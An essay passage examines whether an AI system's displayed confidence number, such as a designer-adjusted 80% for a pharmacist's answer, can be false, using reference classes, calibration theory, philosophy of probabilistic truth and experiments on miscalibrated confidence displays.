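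Hájek could reply that the choice of table belongs in the condition too, so that the probability is "given this description and this table". That would bring him close to Höltgen's own view, which is that every probability is the output of a prediction method. A prediction method describes a case, leaving out most of its details, and then uses a rule to turn the description into a number. Höltgen applies this even to dice. A gambler who gives each face of an eight-sided die a probability of 1/8 has described the die as symmetrical and ignored how the thrower holds it. In the 1960s, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual equal odds, and used it successfully in casinos. The equal odds were the output of a method that ignored information Thorp and Shannon used, not a property of the wheel.

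This conflicts with Hubert's view that physics supplies one privileged description, the positions and momenta of all the particles involved, and that some probabilities therefore have an objective basis. The dispute matters more for roulette than for the pharmacist's number, which Hubert's account probably doesn't cover.

If probabilities come from methods, people need a reason to prefer one method to another. Höltgen's reason is calibration in a broad sense. A set of predictions is calibrated if its sum equals the number of predicted events that happen:

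$$\sum_i p_i=\sum_i Y_i.$$

The predictions in the set can all be different, but Höltgen argues that the sets they are calibrated on should consist of cases with equal stakes.

Suppose 300 pharmacists each act on one of the system's answers, gaining one unit if it is right and losing four if it is wrong. Their total depends only on how many answers are right. With 252 right and 48 wrong, they gain $252-4\times48=60$ units. A displayed confidence of 84% predicts exactly this total, because $300\times0.84=252$. The original 75% would predict a loss of 75 units, and the adjusted 80% would predict breaking even.

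When stakes vary, the proof sorts the cases by stakes and repeats the argument for each pile. Let $u_i(1)$ be the payoff in case $i$ if the answer is right and $u_i(0)$ the payoff if it is wrong. Among cases with the same $u_i(1)$, the total from right answers is that payoff times the number of right answers, which calibration on the pile makes equal to the sum of the predictions. The same reasoning covers the wrong answers, and adding up the piles gives

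$$\sum_i\bigl[Y_i\,u_i(1)+(1-Y_i)\,u_i(0)\bigr]=\sum_i\bigl[p_i\,u_i(1)+(1-p_i)\,u_i(0)\bigr].$$

The left side is the total payoff people actually receive, and the right side is the total expected payoff according to the predictions. If the predictions for two policies are both calibrated in this way, the policy with the higher expected total also has the higher actual total.

The result also explains why the usual kind of calibration, at each displayed number, is useful. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 3, so carrying one is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at every number they use, 25% is the best cutoff in practice as well as in theory. Someone who minds getting wet more can use a lower cutoff with the same forecasts. However, a forecaster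 who gives the average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, so Höltgen adds that forecasts should be informative.

On this account, the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose the method that should be calibrated on the cases they care about. Suppose a company wants to know how its pharmacists will fare, with the stakes above. The display that sorts by user predicts their total correctly. A regulator who cares about rare drugs would choose the display that sorts by subject. For the 200 answers about rare drugs, that display correctly predicts a loss of 200 units, while the display that sorts by user predicts a loss of only about 82.

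The choice of cases doesn't always settle the number. Two displays can both match the record for pharmacists, for rare drugs and overall, while one gives 50% and the other 90% to the ten answers pharmacists received about rare drugs. The stakes also depend on the users, and a designer may not know them. If a wrong answer about a rare drug does more harm than one about a common drug, even a company that cares only about its pharmacists' total needs to calibrate the two kinds of answer separately.

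Past calibration also doesn't guarantee future calibration. Höltgen proves a bound for samples from a fixed collection of cases. If a method's average error over the whole collection is 20 points, at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would make the error look smaller than 5 points. For samples of 500, the bound falls to 0.4%. For the ten answers in the pharmacist's narrowest group, the same formula gives 89%, which is almost no protection. The bound offers no protection if future questions come from a different mix of users.

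A company that handles thousands of answers can plan around totals, but the pharmacist has to decide about one patient. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for in a few grave decisions, and he suggests more caution there than in everyday ones. He discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. He thinks she could rightly call it her own risk, as long as she understood that the number came from a method and was not a fact about her body. Good past calibration still gives her some reason to take the number seriously, but the reference class problem seems to remain, since she has to decide which method's number to use.

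Höltgen also applies calibration to ranges, which connects his view to Joyce's. A set of ranges is calibrated if the number of right answers falls between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If the AI showed "60% to 84%" on all 1,000 answers in the pharmacist's record, the ranges would be calibrated, because 750 answers were right and the sums are 600 and 840. The same range is also calibrated for pharmacists, for rare drugs and for the ten answers in both groups. But "0% to 100%" is calibrated for every possible group, so the test is useful only if the ranges are narrow. A cautious company could plan on the lower end, which Höltgen sees as a way to allow for risk aversion.

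### Where the views part

Some of these views are compatible. Uniqueness concerns how many attitudes the evidence supports, and imprecise credence concerns what kind, so a philosopher could hold that the evidence supports exactly one range. Hájek and Höltgen address what a probability is. Someone could accept Höltgen's account and still think that only one method is reasonable for a given purpose.

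White and Schoenfield disagree substantively about whether there can be a right credence that no principle explains, but their dispute over what "rational" means may be less substantial. In *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that, on some views, the disagreement between the two camps is close to merely verbal. For the two designers, the practical question is whether either should change their number after learning that an equally careful person reached a different one. Elga and his critics disagree about whether a bad series of choices shows a fault in the beliefs behind it or only in the rule for choosing. Hájek and Höltgen disagree about whether a complete description of the case fixes a number.

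These disagreements affect what a display of 80% could depart from.

| View | What the evidence supports for the pharmacist's answer | What the 80% could depart from |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness, with exact credences | One number, which nobody knows how to calculate | That number |
| Permissivism | Several numbers, which depend on a person's standards | The designer's own credence |
| Imprecise credence | A range, such as 62% to 81% | The range, but no single number |
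| Hájek | 84%, 60% or 70%, each with its own condition | The number for a stated condition |
| Höltgen | Whatever a suitable method gives | The output of that method |

The row for permissivism depends on the view, held by many permissivists, that different people may have different credences on the same evidence but each person's standards allow that person only one. A designer whose standards lead to 75% then has a number to depart from, even though a colleague could reasonably have arrived at 80%.

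## Is a number inside the defensible range ever a false statement?

Even views that allow several credences rule out some numbers. For example, nobody could defend telling the pharmacist that her answer is 5% likely to be right. The defensible range for an answer is the set of confidence numbers that the evidence and the accepted groupings do not rule out. Suppose the range for the pharmacist's answer runs from 60%, the rate for rare drugs, to 84%, the rate for pharmacists, which includes the adjusted 80%. Assume also that a displayed number is a statement by the designers to the user.

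The designers can now defend their 80% with an argument from ambiguity:

1. A statement is false only if it misstates a fact.
2. No fact fixes one number as the probability that the pharmacist's answer is right.
3. So no number inside the defensible range is false.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. Suppose a man has two sisters, aged 30 and 40, and somebody says "his sister is 35" without specifying which one. "His sister" has no single correct age, but 35 is wrong for both. The 80% figure has the same problem. The recorded rates are 60%, 70%, 75% and 84%, so 80% is inside the range but isn't the rate for any named group.

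To repair the argument, the designers need a stronger second premise, that for every number in the range, something could make that number true. Whether this premise holds depends on what "80%" on the screen means, which can be read in at least six ways.

### A claim about the answer itself

The number could describe the answer itself, either its physical chance of being right or whether it is right. It could then misstate a fact, even one that no user can know. Because the answer is already right or wrong, only 100% or 0% could be true.

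A short argument seems to require this reading for every probability of a settled event. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, discusses it for a coin that has landed but nobody has looked at. For the pharmacist's answer, the argument is that the answer is either right or wrong. If it is right, it is certain to be right, so it isn't 80% likely to be. If it is wrong, it isn't 80% likely to be right either. So it isn't 80% likely to be right. The same steps would refute 75% and every other number between 0% and 100%.

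Sarah Moss, whose 2018 book argues that people can have knowledge of probabilities, thinks the argument misuses its opening step. It is true that the answer is either right or wrong, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that the answer is either certainly right or certainly wrong. Before anyone has checked, neither is certain. MacFarlane agrees with her on this point. A speaker who doesn't know the outcome can therefore resist the conclusion.

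Designers who accept the outcome reading can't use the argument from ambiguity, because its second premise is false on that reading. But the unadjusted 75% is then false too.

### A rate in a group that nobody names

"80%" could also be short for "80% of the answers in this group were right". The statement is then incomplete until the context supplies the group, much as "tall" is incomplete until we know whether the speaker means tall for a basketball player or for a ten-year-old. MacFarlane is suspicious of theories that give words a hidden part speakers have no natural way of stating. That objection doesn't apply here, because speakers can name the group in ordinary English, as in "among answers to pharmacists".

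If the context picks out pharmacists as the relevant group, the rate is 84% and the displayed number is four points too low. People often speak more loosely than that without saying anything false. *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission* (Icard, 2019) gives the example of someone who earns 3,287.23 euros a month and says "3,000 euros". This is fine in most conversations. But rounding the price of a flat from 220,000 euros down to 200,000 on a tax return would be a false statement, because the standard of precision there is much higher.

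The 80% cannot be a rounded 84%. The pharmacist has seen the same system display 75%, so she can tell that it is precise to at least five points, and 84% rounded to the nearest five is 85%. The 80% is therefore false for pharmacists, and it is further off for the other three groups in the record.

If the context doesn't supply a group of answers that the 80% describes, the displayed number isn't yet a complete claim, so it can't be false. A note such as "based on similar past answers" wouldn't help, because the dispute is about which answers count as similar. But 5% and 99% couldn't be false either without a group, so this doesn't show that there is anything special about the numbers inside the range.

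The word "ambiguity" also fits the situation less well than it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, someone who uses an ambiguous word can settle what they meant without departing from its literal meaning. For example, someone who says "child" can specify whether they meant "offspring" or "young person". A designer who displays 84% can do the same by saying "I meant pharmacists". A designer who displays 80% has no named group to point to. They could search the record for one afterwards, but they would be choosing the group to fit the number.

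Learning that a word has a second meaning also gives a speaker no reason to doubt a claim that uses the first. Someone can still believe that all bachelors are men after learning that "bachelor" can also mean a young male seal. But if the pharmacist sees 84% and then learns that only 60% of answers about rare drugs were right, she should become less confident in the answer on her screen. She can still believe that 84% of answers to pharmacists were right, but she may have to give up the claim that this answer is 84% likely to be right.

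Moss uses a version of the gatecrasher puzzle to separate the two kinds of statement. The organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the crowd climbed over the fence to avoid paying. She accepts that this justifies a 60% credence that Elwood, one of the spectators, climbed over. But she denies that the organisers know that he is 60% likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic. If she is right, someone can know a group's rate without knowing that the matching statement about one member is true. A confidence number beside one answer looks more like the statement about Elwood than the statement about the crowd.

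### Every acceptable grouping, or just one

One could also judge the displayed number against every acceptable group, without relying on the context to pick one. Supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vague words, takes this approach. It holds that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise has no truth value. For example, some acceptable cutoffs for "tall" include a man who is 1.8 metres tall and others don't, so "he is tall" has no truth value. But "either he is tall or he isn't" is true, because it holds whichever cutoff is used.

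Under subvaluationism, by contrast, a statement is true if it is true on at least one acceptable way of making it precise, and false if it is false on at least one, so a borderline statement is both true and false. The table applies both theories to the pharmacist's answer, with the four groups in the record replacing the possible cutoffs.

| On the screen | Supervaluationism | Subvaluationism |
|---|---|---|
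| 84% | Neither true nor false | Both true and false |
| 80% | False | False |
| Between 60% and 84% | True | True |

The two theories disagree about 84% but agree about 80%, which is false in every named group. To rescue it, the designers have to count ways of weighing groups together as acceptable, as well as the groups themselves. That is a reasonable thing to ask for. Suppose they start from the pharmacists' 84%, treat this guess as worth 25 checked answers, and add the seven right answers out of ten from the narrowest group. The standard Bayesian estimate is then

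$$\frac{7+25\times0.84}{10+25}=\frac{28}{35}=80\%.$$

A weight of 25 is no more arbitrary than a weight of 40. If such estimates count, the 80% is neither true nor false under supervaluationism, and both true and false under subvaluationism. Only supervaluationism then supports the designers' conclusion that the number isn't false, but under it the number isn't true either.

Supervaluationism has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses it to defend adjusted confidence. Each acceptable grouping gives the pharmacist's answer exactly one rate, so "The answer has exactly one correct confidence number" is true on every grouping, and therefore true. But the theory doesn't make any particular number the correct one. Similarly, with a vague word like "child", a supervaluationist has to say that some human being was a child on one day and no longer a child on the next, but also that childhood has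 no sharp end. Critics doubt that these two claims are consistent. In the pharmacist's case, the designers would have to assert that there is one true number, which they wanted to deny, and then explain that they didn't mean it in the ordinary way.

The range does better than any single number, but it is less certain to be true than the table suggests. The philosopher Michael Tye objected that a sentence isn't yet true if nobody has made it precise, even if it would be true however they did so. On his view, "between 60% and 84%" also has no truth value until somebody names a group. The designers could avoid this dispute by displaying "the success rates in the relevant groups run from 60% to 84%", which is a fact about past answers only. The narrowest group has only ten answers, so its long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93% and may fall outside the range.

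A range also suggests more than it literally states. Icard and Égré discuss a buyer who tells a nosy neighbour that the flat cost between 50,000 and 300,000 euros. This suggests that it might have cost 51,000, though the buyer knows it didn't. A display of "between 60% and 84%" similarly suggests that both ends are possible. In the pharmacist's case they are, since each is the rate in a group that contains her answer.

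### Half-truths

Icard and Égré call a claim a half-truth if it is true on one interpretation and false on another. In one of their examples, somebody invites you to dinner tomorrow, and you are free but would rather stay at home and watch television. If you reply "I have an engagement", you are lying, because that is false on every acceptable interpretation of "engagement". If you reply "I am busy", your answer is somewhere between a lie and an honest answer, because it is true in the sense that you will be busy watching television.

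Showing the pharmacist 84% is like saying "I am busy", because the figure is true of one of the groups she belongs to. The same goes for the unadjusted 75%, which is the rate for all answers but not for any smaller group in the record. Showing her 80% is more like saying "I have an engagement", unless weighing methods count as acceptable, in which case it is also like "I am busy".

How far a speaker can get away with a half-truth depends on the setting. In one of two legal disputes that Icard and Égré compare, President Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky. When his opponents produced a written definition of the term, he argued that receiving oral sex fell outside it. Most people would reject that reading in an ordinary conversation, but his accusers had to show that the statement was unequivocally false, so one reading of the definition that made his denial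 true was enough to protect him.

Ferrero, which makes the chocolate spread Nutella, was less successful. A customer in California sued it for advertising Nutella as healthy when the spread contained so much sugar and fat. Ferrero replied that food can be healthy in several respects. It said chocolate has some benefits and Nutella was low in sodium. The company eventually had to stop advertising Nutella as healthy. Icard and Égré attribute the outcome partly to how people interpret unqualified claims. When a word has a weak reading and a strong one, listeners usually assume the strong one, so they take "healthy" to mean healthy in most respects or all of them.

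A confidence display is closer to the advertisement. The user acts on the number, can't question the designers about it, and will probably assume that it applies to her case without qualification. That favours the strict standard, under which a bare 84% is neither true nor simply false when given to a pharmacist who asks about a rare drug. The comparison is imperfect because Ferrero's customers could agree that sugar is bad for them, whereas nobody can tell the pharmacist which group matters more.

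The kind of vagueness matters too. Speakers often use vague words because they are uncertain, and this can make them more informative. Someone who saw a crowd of 93 at a party, and couldn't count it, does better to say "about 100" than "between 20 and 200" or "at least 100", which is false. Displaying "about 75%" would convey the spread honestly, which "75%" doesn't. An exact-looking 80% gives the user no sign that several numbers were possible, so she has no reason to ask about the others.

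### The output of a method

On the fifth reading, a confidence number describes the system rather than the answer. Höltgen treats probabilities as the outputs of methods and doesn't say when statements about them are true, but an account follows naturally. "80%" would be true if the system's calibrated method gives 80% for this answer, just as "the kitchen thermometer reads 21 degrees" is true if that is what it reads.

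On this reading, two displays can show different numbers without either being false. The display that sorts by user gives 84% and the display that sorts by subject gives 60%, and each correctly reports its own output. The displayed 80% is false, because the method gave 75% and the designers changed it without telling anyone. Someone could prove this from the company's own logs. The second premise of the argument from ambiguity fails here because a fact about the software fixes a number, even though no fact about the drugs does.

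On this reading, adjustment also differs from the ordinary correction of raw scores, because correction is part of the method and adjustment happens after the method has finished.

The designers might reply that the adjustment is the last step of a longer method, which meets Höltgen's definition of a prediction method and outputs 80%. But then the longer method has to be calibrated as well. Suppose they raise the number to 80% for all 300 pharmacists in the record. That predicts 240 right answers, and 252 were right, so it is off by 4 percentage points. The original 75% predicted 225 and was off by 9. The adjusted number is therefore better calibrated for pharmacists as a group.

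This is only a limited defense of the designers. They chose 80% because pharmacists were ignoring good advice, and the better calibration was a side effect. If pharmacists had been trusting the system too much, the designers would have lowered the number, perhaps to 65%, which is also inside the defensible range but would be off by 19 points for the same 300 answers. If they raised all 1,000 answers to 80%, they would be predicting 800 right answers when only 750 were right. A number inside the range can therefore be miscalibrated for a particular group of answers, including the one the designers care about, so they would have to check.

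The outcome of a single case doesn't settle the matter either way. A wrong answer from the pharmacist wouldn't show that the method gave some number other than 80%. Höltgen argues that we can usually say in hindsight which prediction would have been better for one event, but that validating a method takes many predictions.

### A number that expresses confidence

On all the readings so far, 80% describes something. Moss thinks probability talk works differently. She holds that believing it is likely to snow is just having a high credence that it will snow, not believing that the physical chance of snow is high, that it snows on most days like this one, that the evidence favours snow, or that some person is confident of it. Someone who says "it will probably snow" expresses their credence without reporting it, much as someone who groans expresses pain without describing it.

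On the simplest version of this view, an expressed credence has no truth value. The 80% then can't be false, and the first premise of the argument from ambiguity gives the designers the result they want. But 5% and 99% can't be false either, so, as with the unnamed group, the defence also covers numbers far outside the range.

People do call probability statements true and false, however. As Easwaran (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of Moss's book, points out, it seems true that the Earth will probably warm by at least 1°C in the next century and false that it will probably warm by at least 10°C. Moss wants to keep such talk, since she thinks people can know probabilities and nobody can know something that isn't true. She therefore gives probability statements a content of their own. As *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* sets out, the content of "the probability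 that $P$ is 0.6" is the set of all probability functions that give $P$ that value. For the pharmacist's answer, the contents of the adjusted number and of the range are

$$\{\mu : \mu(\text{right})=0.8\}\quad\text{and}\quad\{\mu : 0.6\le\mu(\text{right})\le0.84\}.$$

A person believes a probability statement if their own credences fall inside the set it expresses. On this account, calling the statement true is little more than accepting it. A designer whose credence in the answer is 75% falls inside the set for the range but outside the set for 80%, so in their view the range is true and the 80% they display is false. A colleague who weighs the groups differently and reaches 80% could call the same display true.

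People with different information can disagree about how likely something is without either seeming to be at fault. In MacFarlane's coin example, I seem to know before I look that heads is 50% likely. I also know that once I look, I will know that it isn't, because I will be certain of heads or certain of tails. If knowledge has to be true, these can't both be knowledge. MacFarlane's solution is to make a statement's truth depend on the information of the person judging it, so "50% likely" is true when I judge it before looking and false when I judge it afterward.

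Moss doesn't relativise truth. In one of her examples, a criminal has good reason to believe that Bond is probably in London, but Bond is somewhere else. Moss says the belief is justified but false, because it is inconsistent with the truth about where he is. The same reasoning applies to the pharmacist's answer once a pharmacologist has checked it. If the answer was wrong, "80% likely to be right" is inconsistent with that, and if it was right, any number below 100% is inconsistent with that. Either way, the pharmacologist must call 75% false as well as 80%. For MacFarlane, by contrast, the pharmacologist can call 80% false without implying that the designer who believed it did anything incorrect, given what they knew.

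Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, argues that Moss's thin notion of truth works formally but leaves her unable to answer sceptical arguments that would make knowledge of probabilities rare or even impossible. Schimmelpfennig proposes a relative notion of truth centred on objective chances. That would give the 80% an objective chance to match, but it is hard to say what that chance would be for a settled question about two drugs.

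A displayed number can express a credence only if somebody holds that credence. If the designers are at 75%, and so is the system, supposing it has a credence at all, then nobody holds the 80% on the screen. The display is then like a false smile, which people object to even though it isn't a false statement. Definitions of lying that refer to the speaker's beliefs depend more on this kind of mismatch than on the number itself. One example is Marsili's definition in *Lying and Certainty*, on which a liar believes the claim is more likely false than true.

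### How the readings compare

In every case where the 80% is not false, it is not true either. The table compares it with the unadjusted 75% because an objection that applies equally to both numbers doesn't count against the adjustment.

| What the number states | Adjusted 80% | Unadjusted 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's chance or outcome | False | False |
| A rate in an unnamed group | Incomplete, and false for each of the four named groups | Incomplete, and true if the group is all answers |
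| Something true only if every acceptable grouping agrees | False, or neither true nor false if weighing methods count | Neither true nor false |
| Something true if one acceptable grouping yields it | False, or both true and false if weighing methods count | Both true and false |
| The output of a calibrated method | False after an undisclosed change | True |
| A credence, with no truth value | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

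The method reading, on which a confidence number reports the output of a calibrated method, distinguishes the two numbers most clearly, and designers partly control whether it applies. If the company's website promises calibrated confidence numbers, or its trainers tell pharmacists that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time, users will reasonably read the number this way, and an undisclosed change makes it false. A bare percentage with no explanation leaves more readings open, so the argument from ambiguity is strongest for the companies that tell their users least.

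## Where does the defensible range end?

The range from 60% to 84% came from the groups that the engineers happened to record. If every possible group counted, the range would run from 0% to 100%, so no displayed number could fall outside it.

### Every number is the rate of some group

The engineers' record has 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. To defend 80%, a designer can define a group by listing the wordings of the questions behind any 16 right answers and any 4 wrong ones, then adding the pharmacist's new question. The group's past success rate is 80%. One right answer and 19 wrong ones would give 5%, and 99 right answers and one wrong one would give 99%. Practically every number is the success rate of some group that contains the pharmacist's question, so the existence of such a group can't count in favour of any particular number.

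Assembled groups needn't be small. In a record with $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, the largest group with success rate $p$ has about

$$\min\left(\frac{a}{p},\;\frac{b}{1-p}\right)$$

answers. For 80% that is 935 answers, 748 right and 187 wrong, which leaves out only 65 of the 1,000. Even 5% has a group of 260.

A designer can also end up with such a group by accident. Suppose irrelevant descriptions, such as the weekday of the question or the first letter of the drug's name, each pick out 20 answers more or less at random. About 19% of random groups of 20 contain exactly 16 right answers, so someone who tries ten descriptions has about an 88% chance of finding at least one group that is exactly 80% right.

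### Which groups should count?

One possible limit is to accept only groups that somebody named before knowing which answers were right. This excludes the list of 16 and 4, but it allows "questions asked on a Tuesday". It also excludes useful groups that engineers might notice only after seeing the results, such as answers where the model weighed several plausible options. A looser rule lets engineers find a group in old answers as long as they measure its rate on new ones. If the weekday is irrelevant, a Tuesday group that scored 80% on 20 old answers will drift back towards 75% on new ones.

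Group size also limits the range, since a rate from ten answers is mostly noise. How large a group must be depends on how precise someone decides its rate must be. If a rate must be accurate to within 5 points either way, the 300 answers to pharmacists count, because their rate is accurate to within 4.1 points. The 200 answers about rare drugs don't, because theirs is accurate only to within 6.8 points. The range then runs from 75% to 84%. With a tolerance of 7 points, the rare drugs count again and the range starts at 60%. The choice of tolerance, which has nothing to do with drugs, moves the lower end by 15 points.

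Neither limit excludes a large group designed to produce a particular number. Suppose the designers show 80% to all 300 pharmacists and on 266 answers chosen at random from the 510 that other people received about common drugs. They show 68% on everything else. About 453 of the 566 answers marked 80% are right, so the display is calibrated. The designers can announce the scheme in advance, and 566 answers are enough to measure. But the pool mixes pharmacists, who get right answers 84% of the time, with people who get them 75% of the time, and each pharmacist knows which group she is in.

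A group should count only if belonging to it helps the user decide whether to act on the answer, and if she doesn't already know something that splits the group into parts with different accuracy rates. The pool and the Tuesday questions fail this test. Applied strictly, the test leads back to the ten answers, as Salmon's did, so the designers have to limit it to splits they can measure.

Some relevant groups are impossible to measure. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that decide whether a person or a model should answer each question. Such a system needs groups fine enough to locate the cases where each does better, which is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. For example, the pharmacist may know that her patient has kidney disease. The engineers' record doesn't include this,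 though it could matter more to her decision than anything the record does include.

### One answer and a thousand answers

The remaining limit is that the available data must not refute the number. This limit works very differently for one answer than for a policy. One answer can never refute a confidence of 80%, and a small group of answers is only a slightly better test. If 80% of answers to pharmacists' rare-drug questions were right, a sample of ten would still contain seven or fewer right answers 32% of the time.

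Suppose the designers display 80% on every answer because they like that number. In the table, a number counts as refuted when it differs from the observed rate by more than two standard errors.

| Where the display shows 80% | Answers | Right | Gap in points | Standard error | Refuted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists asking about rare drugs | 10 | 7 | 10 | 14.5 | No |
| All pharmacists | 300 | 252 | 4 | 2.1 | No, but nearly |
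| All questions about rare drugs | 200 | 120 | 20 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 750 | 5 | 1.4 | Yes |

The 10-point gap in the top row is compatible with 80% being right, but the 5-point gap in the bottom row isn't, because the bottom row has a hundred times as many answers. If 80% were the right confidence for everyone, a record with 750 or fewer right answers would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Even so, no single display in that record looked wrong when it appeared.

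The designers can fail in the same way without inventing any numbers. Suppose they display, for each answer, the highest rate among the named groups it belongs to. Pharmacists see 84%, other people asking about common drugs see 79%, and other people asking about rare drugs see 75%. Each figure is the recorded rate of a large, relevant group that contains the answer. But together the figures imply about 797 right answers, and only 750 were right. If the designers always display the lowest rate instead, the figures imply about 700. Both policies are off by about 5 points, as far off as showing everyone 80%. The average displayed number has to stay between about 72% and 78% to avoid being refuted by the record as a whole.

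The record limits how often designers can use the ends of the range, even when it can't rule them out in a particular case. Raising the ten answers from 70% to 80% adds one expected right answer to a total of 750, a change too small for any audit to detect.

For a true rate $r$ and an adjustment of $\delta$, the number of checked answers that it takes to refute the adjustment is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{4\,r(1-r)}{\delta^2}.$$

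If an AI's answers are right 75% of the time, a stated confidence of 80% is defensible until somebody has checked about 300 answers, and 77% is defensible until they have checked about 1,900. Perversely, this limit lets a company defend more numbers by checking fewer answers, and any number by checking none. It therefore works only together with the size limit, which rules out numbers for groups nobody has measured.

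### Changing the group or adding points

Each designer's display raises the confidence number for some people and lowers it for others, but both still predict 750 right answers, apart from rounding. Adding 5 points to everyone's number would raise the prediction to 800.

Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, give this difference a mathematical form. They study a designer who wants to influence a user and may use a limited amount of calibration error to do it. They prove that such a designer can build the best display in two steps, starting from a perfectly calibrated display and then "miscalibrating" it within the limit. In the simplest version, the calibration error is

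$$\sum_p s_p\,\lvert p-r_p\rvert,$$

where $s_p$ is the share of answers displayed at $p$ and $r_p$ is the success rate among them. Switching from 75% for everyone to 84% for pharmacists and 71% for the rest costs nothing except rounding. Adding 5 points for everyone costs 5 points of error.

Raising only the pharmacists' number to 80% moves it closer to their actual rate, but it increases the calibration error from zero to 3.9 points, since the answers still displayed at 75% now go only to other people, for whom the rate is 71%. The designers could remove the error by showing 84% to pharmacists and 71% to everyone else.

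Feng and Tang's theory describes how a self-interested designer would use a given error limit, but not what that limit should be. When the designer's payoff depends only on the number displayed, the designer does best by overstating high numbers, understating low ones and leaving those in the middle unchanged. The theory also assumes that the user takes every number at face value.

A calibrated display can still steer people. A pharmacist who acts only above 80% will act on the display that sorts answers by user and ignore the one that sorts them by subject. But the designers can steer people this way only with rates they have measured. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez made this kind of adjustment in their card game. The gain was small, but they expect finer groups or more data to increase it.

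### An experiment in which raised numbers helped

The best-known evidence for adding points comes from *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). The study used four tasks, each with 32 two-option questions: dating a painting, recognising an American city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in a Reddit comment, and guessing someone's income level from census data. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale between the two options, with the midpoint for complete uncertainty. Then they saw advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer. The researchers told them that the advice was about 80% accurate but never told them which answers were right. The advice came from averaging earlier participants' answers, which stood in for an AI system.

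The researchers first collected about 7,900 responses from 246 Americans, who moved their pointer about half the time after seeing the advice. They then trained two small neural networks on these responses, one to predict whether a person would move the pointer at all and the other to predict how far. Together the networks simulated a user, which let the researchers test different displays.

They changed an advised answer's confidence $p$ to $p'$ by the formula

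$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta,\qquad \alpha,\beta\ge 0,$$

and searched for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that gave the simulated users the best final answers. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ nothing changes. A positive $\beta$ sets a minimum, so $\beta=1$ means that no advice ever appears with less than 73% confidence. The researchers published their fitted curve as a graph without stating the two values, but they report that $\beta$ was large and that the curve therefore jumps at the midpoint.

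Even $\beta=1$ would be a much bigger change than the pharmacist's 5 points. With $\alpha=1$, it turns 55% into 77% and 90% into 96%. The pharmacist's 75% would become 89%, which is higher than the rate in any group on the record. If her answer's number had been 55%, about 20 checked answers like it would be enough to refute the 77%.

The researchers then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the changed numbers. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer improved more with the changed numbers on nearly all the tasks. The researchers repeated the painting and city tasks with British participants, again 50 for each. Final accuracy with the changed numbers was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. With the American and British results combined, a difference in accuracy this large would occur by chance less than 1%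 of the time.

People did better because they followed the advice more, and the advice was more accurate than they were. According to *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, a Stanford HAI news article about the work, people changed their answers far more often when the advice came with 80% to 90% confidence. On paintings, people were right 64% of the time on their own, compared with 90% for the advice. The gain should therefore shrink as the advice gets worse, and in the researchers' simulations it fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

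In a further test of 100 people on paintings, one version showed the same very high confidence on every answer. Adjusted for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original numbers, 28.5 with the fitted curve and 29.1 with the constant number. A constant number can't help anyone tell good advice from bad, so its gain presumably came from persuading people to follow more of the advice. Without the adjustment, the gains were 10.2, 12.8 and 11.2 points. With about 25 people in each group, those differences could easily be noise.

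The original advice was also off, by 7.4 points on average, which Vodrahalli and colleagues call roughly calibrated. Averages of several people's estimates tend to be too close to 50%, so raising them may partly have corrected an error. The researchers say their method isn't ready for practical use, and they didn't test experts.

### An experiment in which shifted numbers hurt

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 126 participants matched photographs to three American cities with the help of a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. For each photograph, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They did ten practice photographs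 and then 30 that counted, and never learned which answers were right.

| Average confidence shown | Share of AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People who saw the raised numbers followed more wrong advice, and those who saw the lowered numbers rejected more correct advice. Only about a quarter of each group noticed that the numbers were inaccurate.

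In a second experiment with 126 new participants, the researchers told them before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on every practice answer. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem, but their accuracy still rose by only 7.0 points with the lowered numbers and 8.0 with the raised ones, compared with 12.5 with the calibrated ones. Many concluded that an AI with bad confidence numbers must also give bad answers, although its accuracy hadn't changed.

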